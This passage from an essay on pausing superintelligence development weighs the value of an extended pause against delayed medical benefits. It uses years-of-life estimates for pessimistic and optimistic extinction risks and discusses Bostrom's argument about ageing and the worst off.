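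That division of work is consistent with MIRI's beliefs, since an organisation doesn't have to do everything it thinks worthwhile. If donors who share those beliefs gave only to campaigns for a halt, that would be harder to explain, because the work on enhancement also needs funding.

The two efforts may also help each other. tsvibt thinks capability researchers can ignore warnings because they see themselves as smarter and better informed than the people who warn them. They would find this harder if there were many people who were obviously smarter and knew more about AI, and nearly all of them said it must not be built. A richer and less anxious society might also be better able to monitor AI developers and negotiate treaties. These effects could make a halt last longer, but only once the enhanced people were old enough for others to listen to them.

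tsvibt applies the same test of sincerity to critics who say that smarter people would make the danger worse. If society turns extra intelligence into harm, tsvibt argues, the critics should be trying to find out why and to fix it, but most of them aren't. This is a fair question to ask of someone who has a remedy in mind. Others may simply believe the problem exists and have no idea how to solve it.

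### Years of life gained and benefits delayed

A pause would have value even if alignment research were hopeless and nothing else useful came of it, because people would be alive during it. A pause planned for 25 years, with a 3 percent risk of collapsing each year, would last about 17 years on average. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone next year without a pause should value those years very highly, even if q is zero and extinction is no less likely afterwards.

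If superintelligence would have gone well, the same years of delay do harm. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, the usual argument for delay treats postponed medical breakthroughs, and the shorter lives that result, as negligible compared with a lower risk of extinction. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to imposing large, definite harms on people alive today for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full.

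Whether that objection applies to a pessimist depends on the numbers. Suppose a one-year delay does nothing to make AI safer. It gives another year to everyone the AI would otherwise have killed, but about 62 million people die of other causes while they wait, and a successful superintelligence might have saved them. Counted in years of life, the gains and losses for everyone now alive are roughly:

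| | Years gained | Years lost if AI would add 40 years to a life | Years lost if AI would add 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (95% risk of extinction) | 7.6 billion | 0.1 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Optimist (40% risk of extinction) | 3.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 52 billion |

For the pessimist, a year's delay benefits people alive today on either assumption about medicine, so the case for it doesn't depend on counting future generations. For the optimist, whether delay is good depends on how long AI could keep people alive. If AI could do so for more than a thousand years, even a short delay does great harm. Bostrom also mentions a 2024 model by the economist C. Jones, in which people can accept a much higher risk from AI if AI reduces death rates.

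These totals combine generations whose interests conflict. A healthy ten-year-old could wait 25 years and still benefit from superintelligence, but most people of 80 could not. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors a shorter wait. This holds only if the launch has a reasonable chance of going well. On the pessimist's numbers, a launch would give an 80-year-old with eight years left a 95 percent chance of losing all of them.

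Fewer people would die during a long pause if medicine could slow ageing. Bostrom considers a case in which people are confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. MIRI's draft treaty would leave medical AI legal, and the biotechnology that Yudkowsky and Soares want might also produce treatments for ageing. If it did, many people alive today could outlive a halt that lasted decades.
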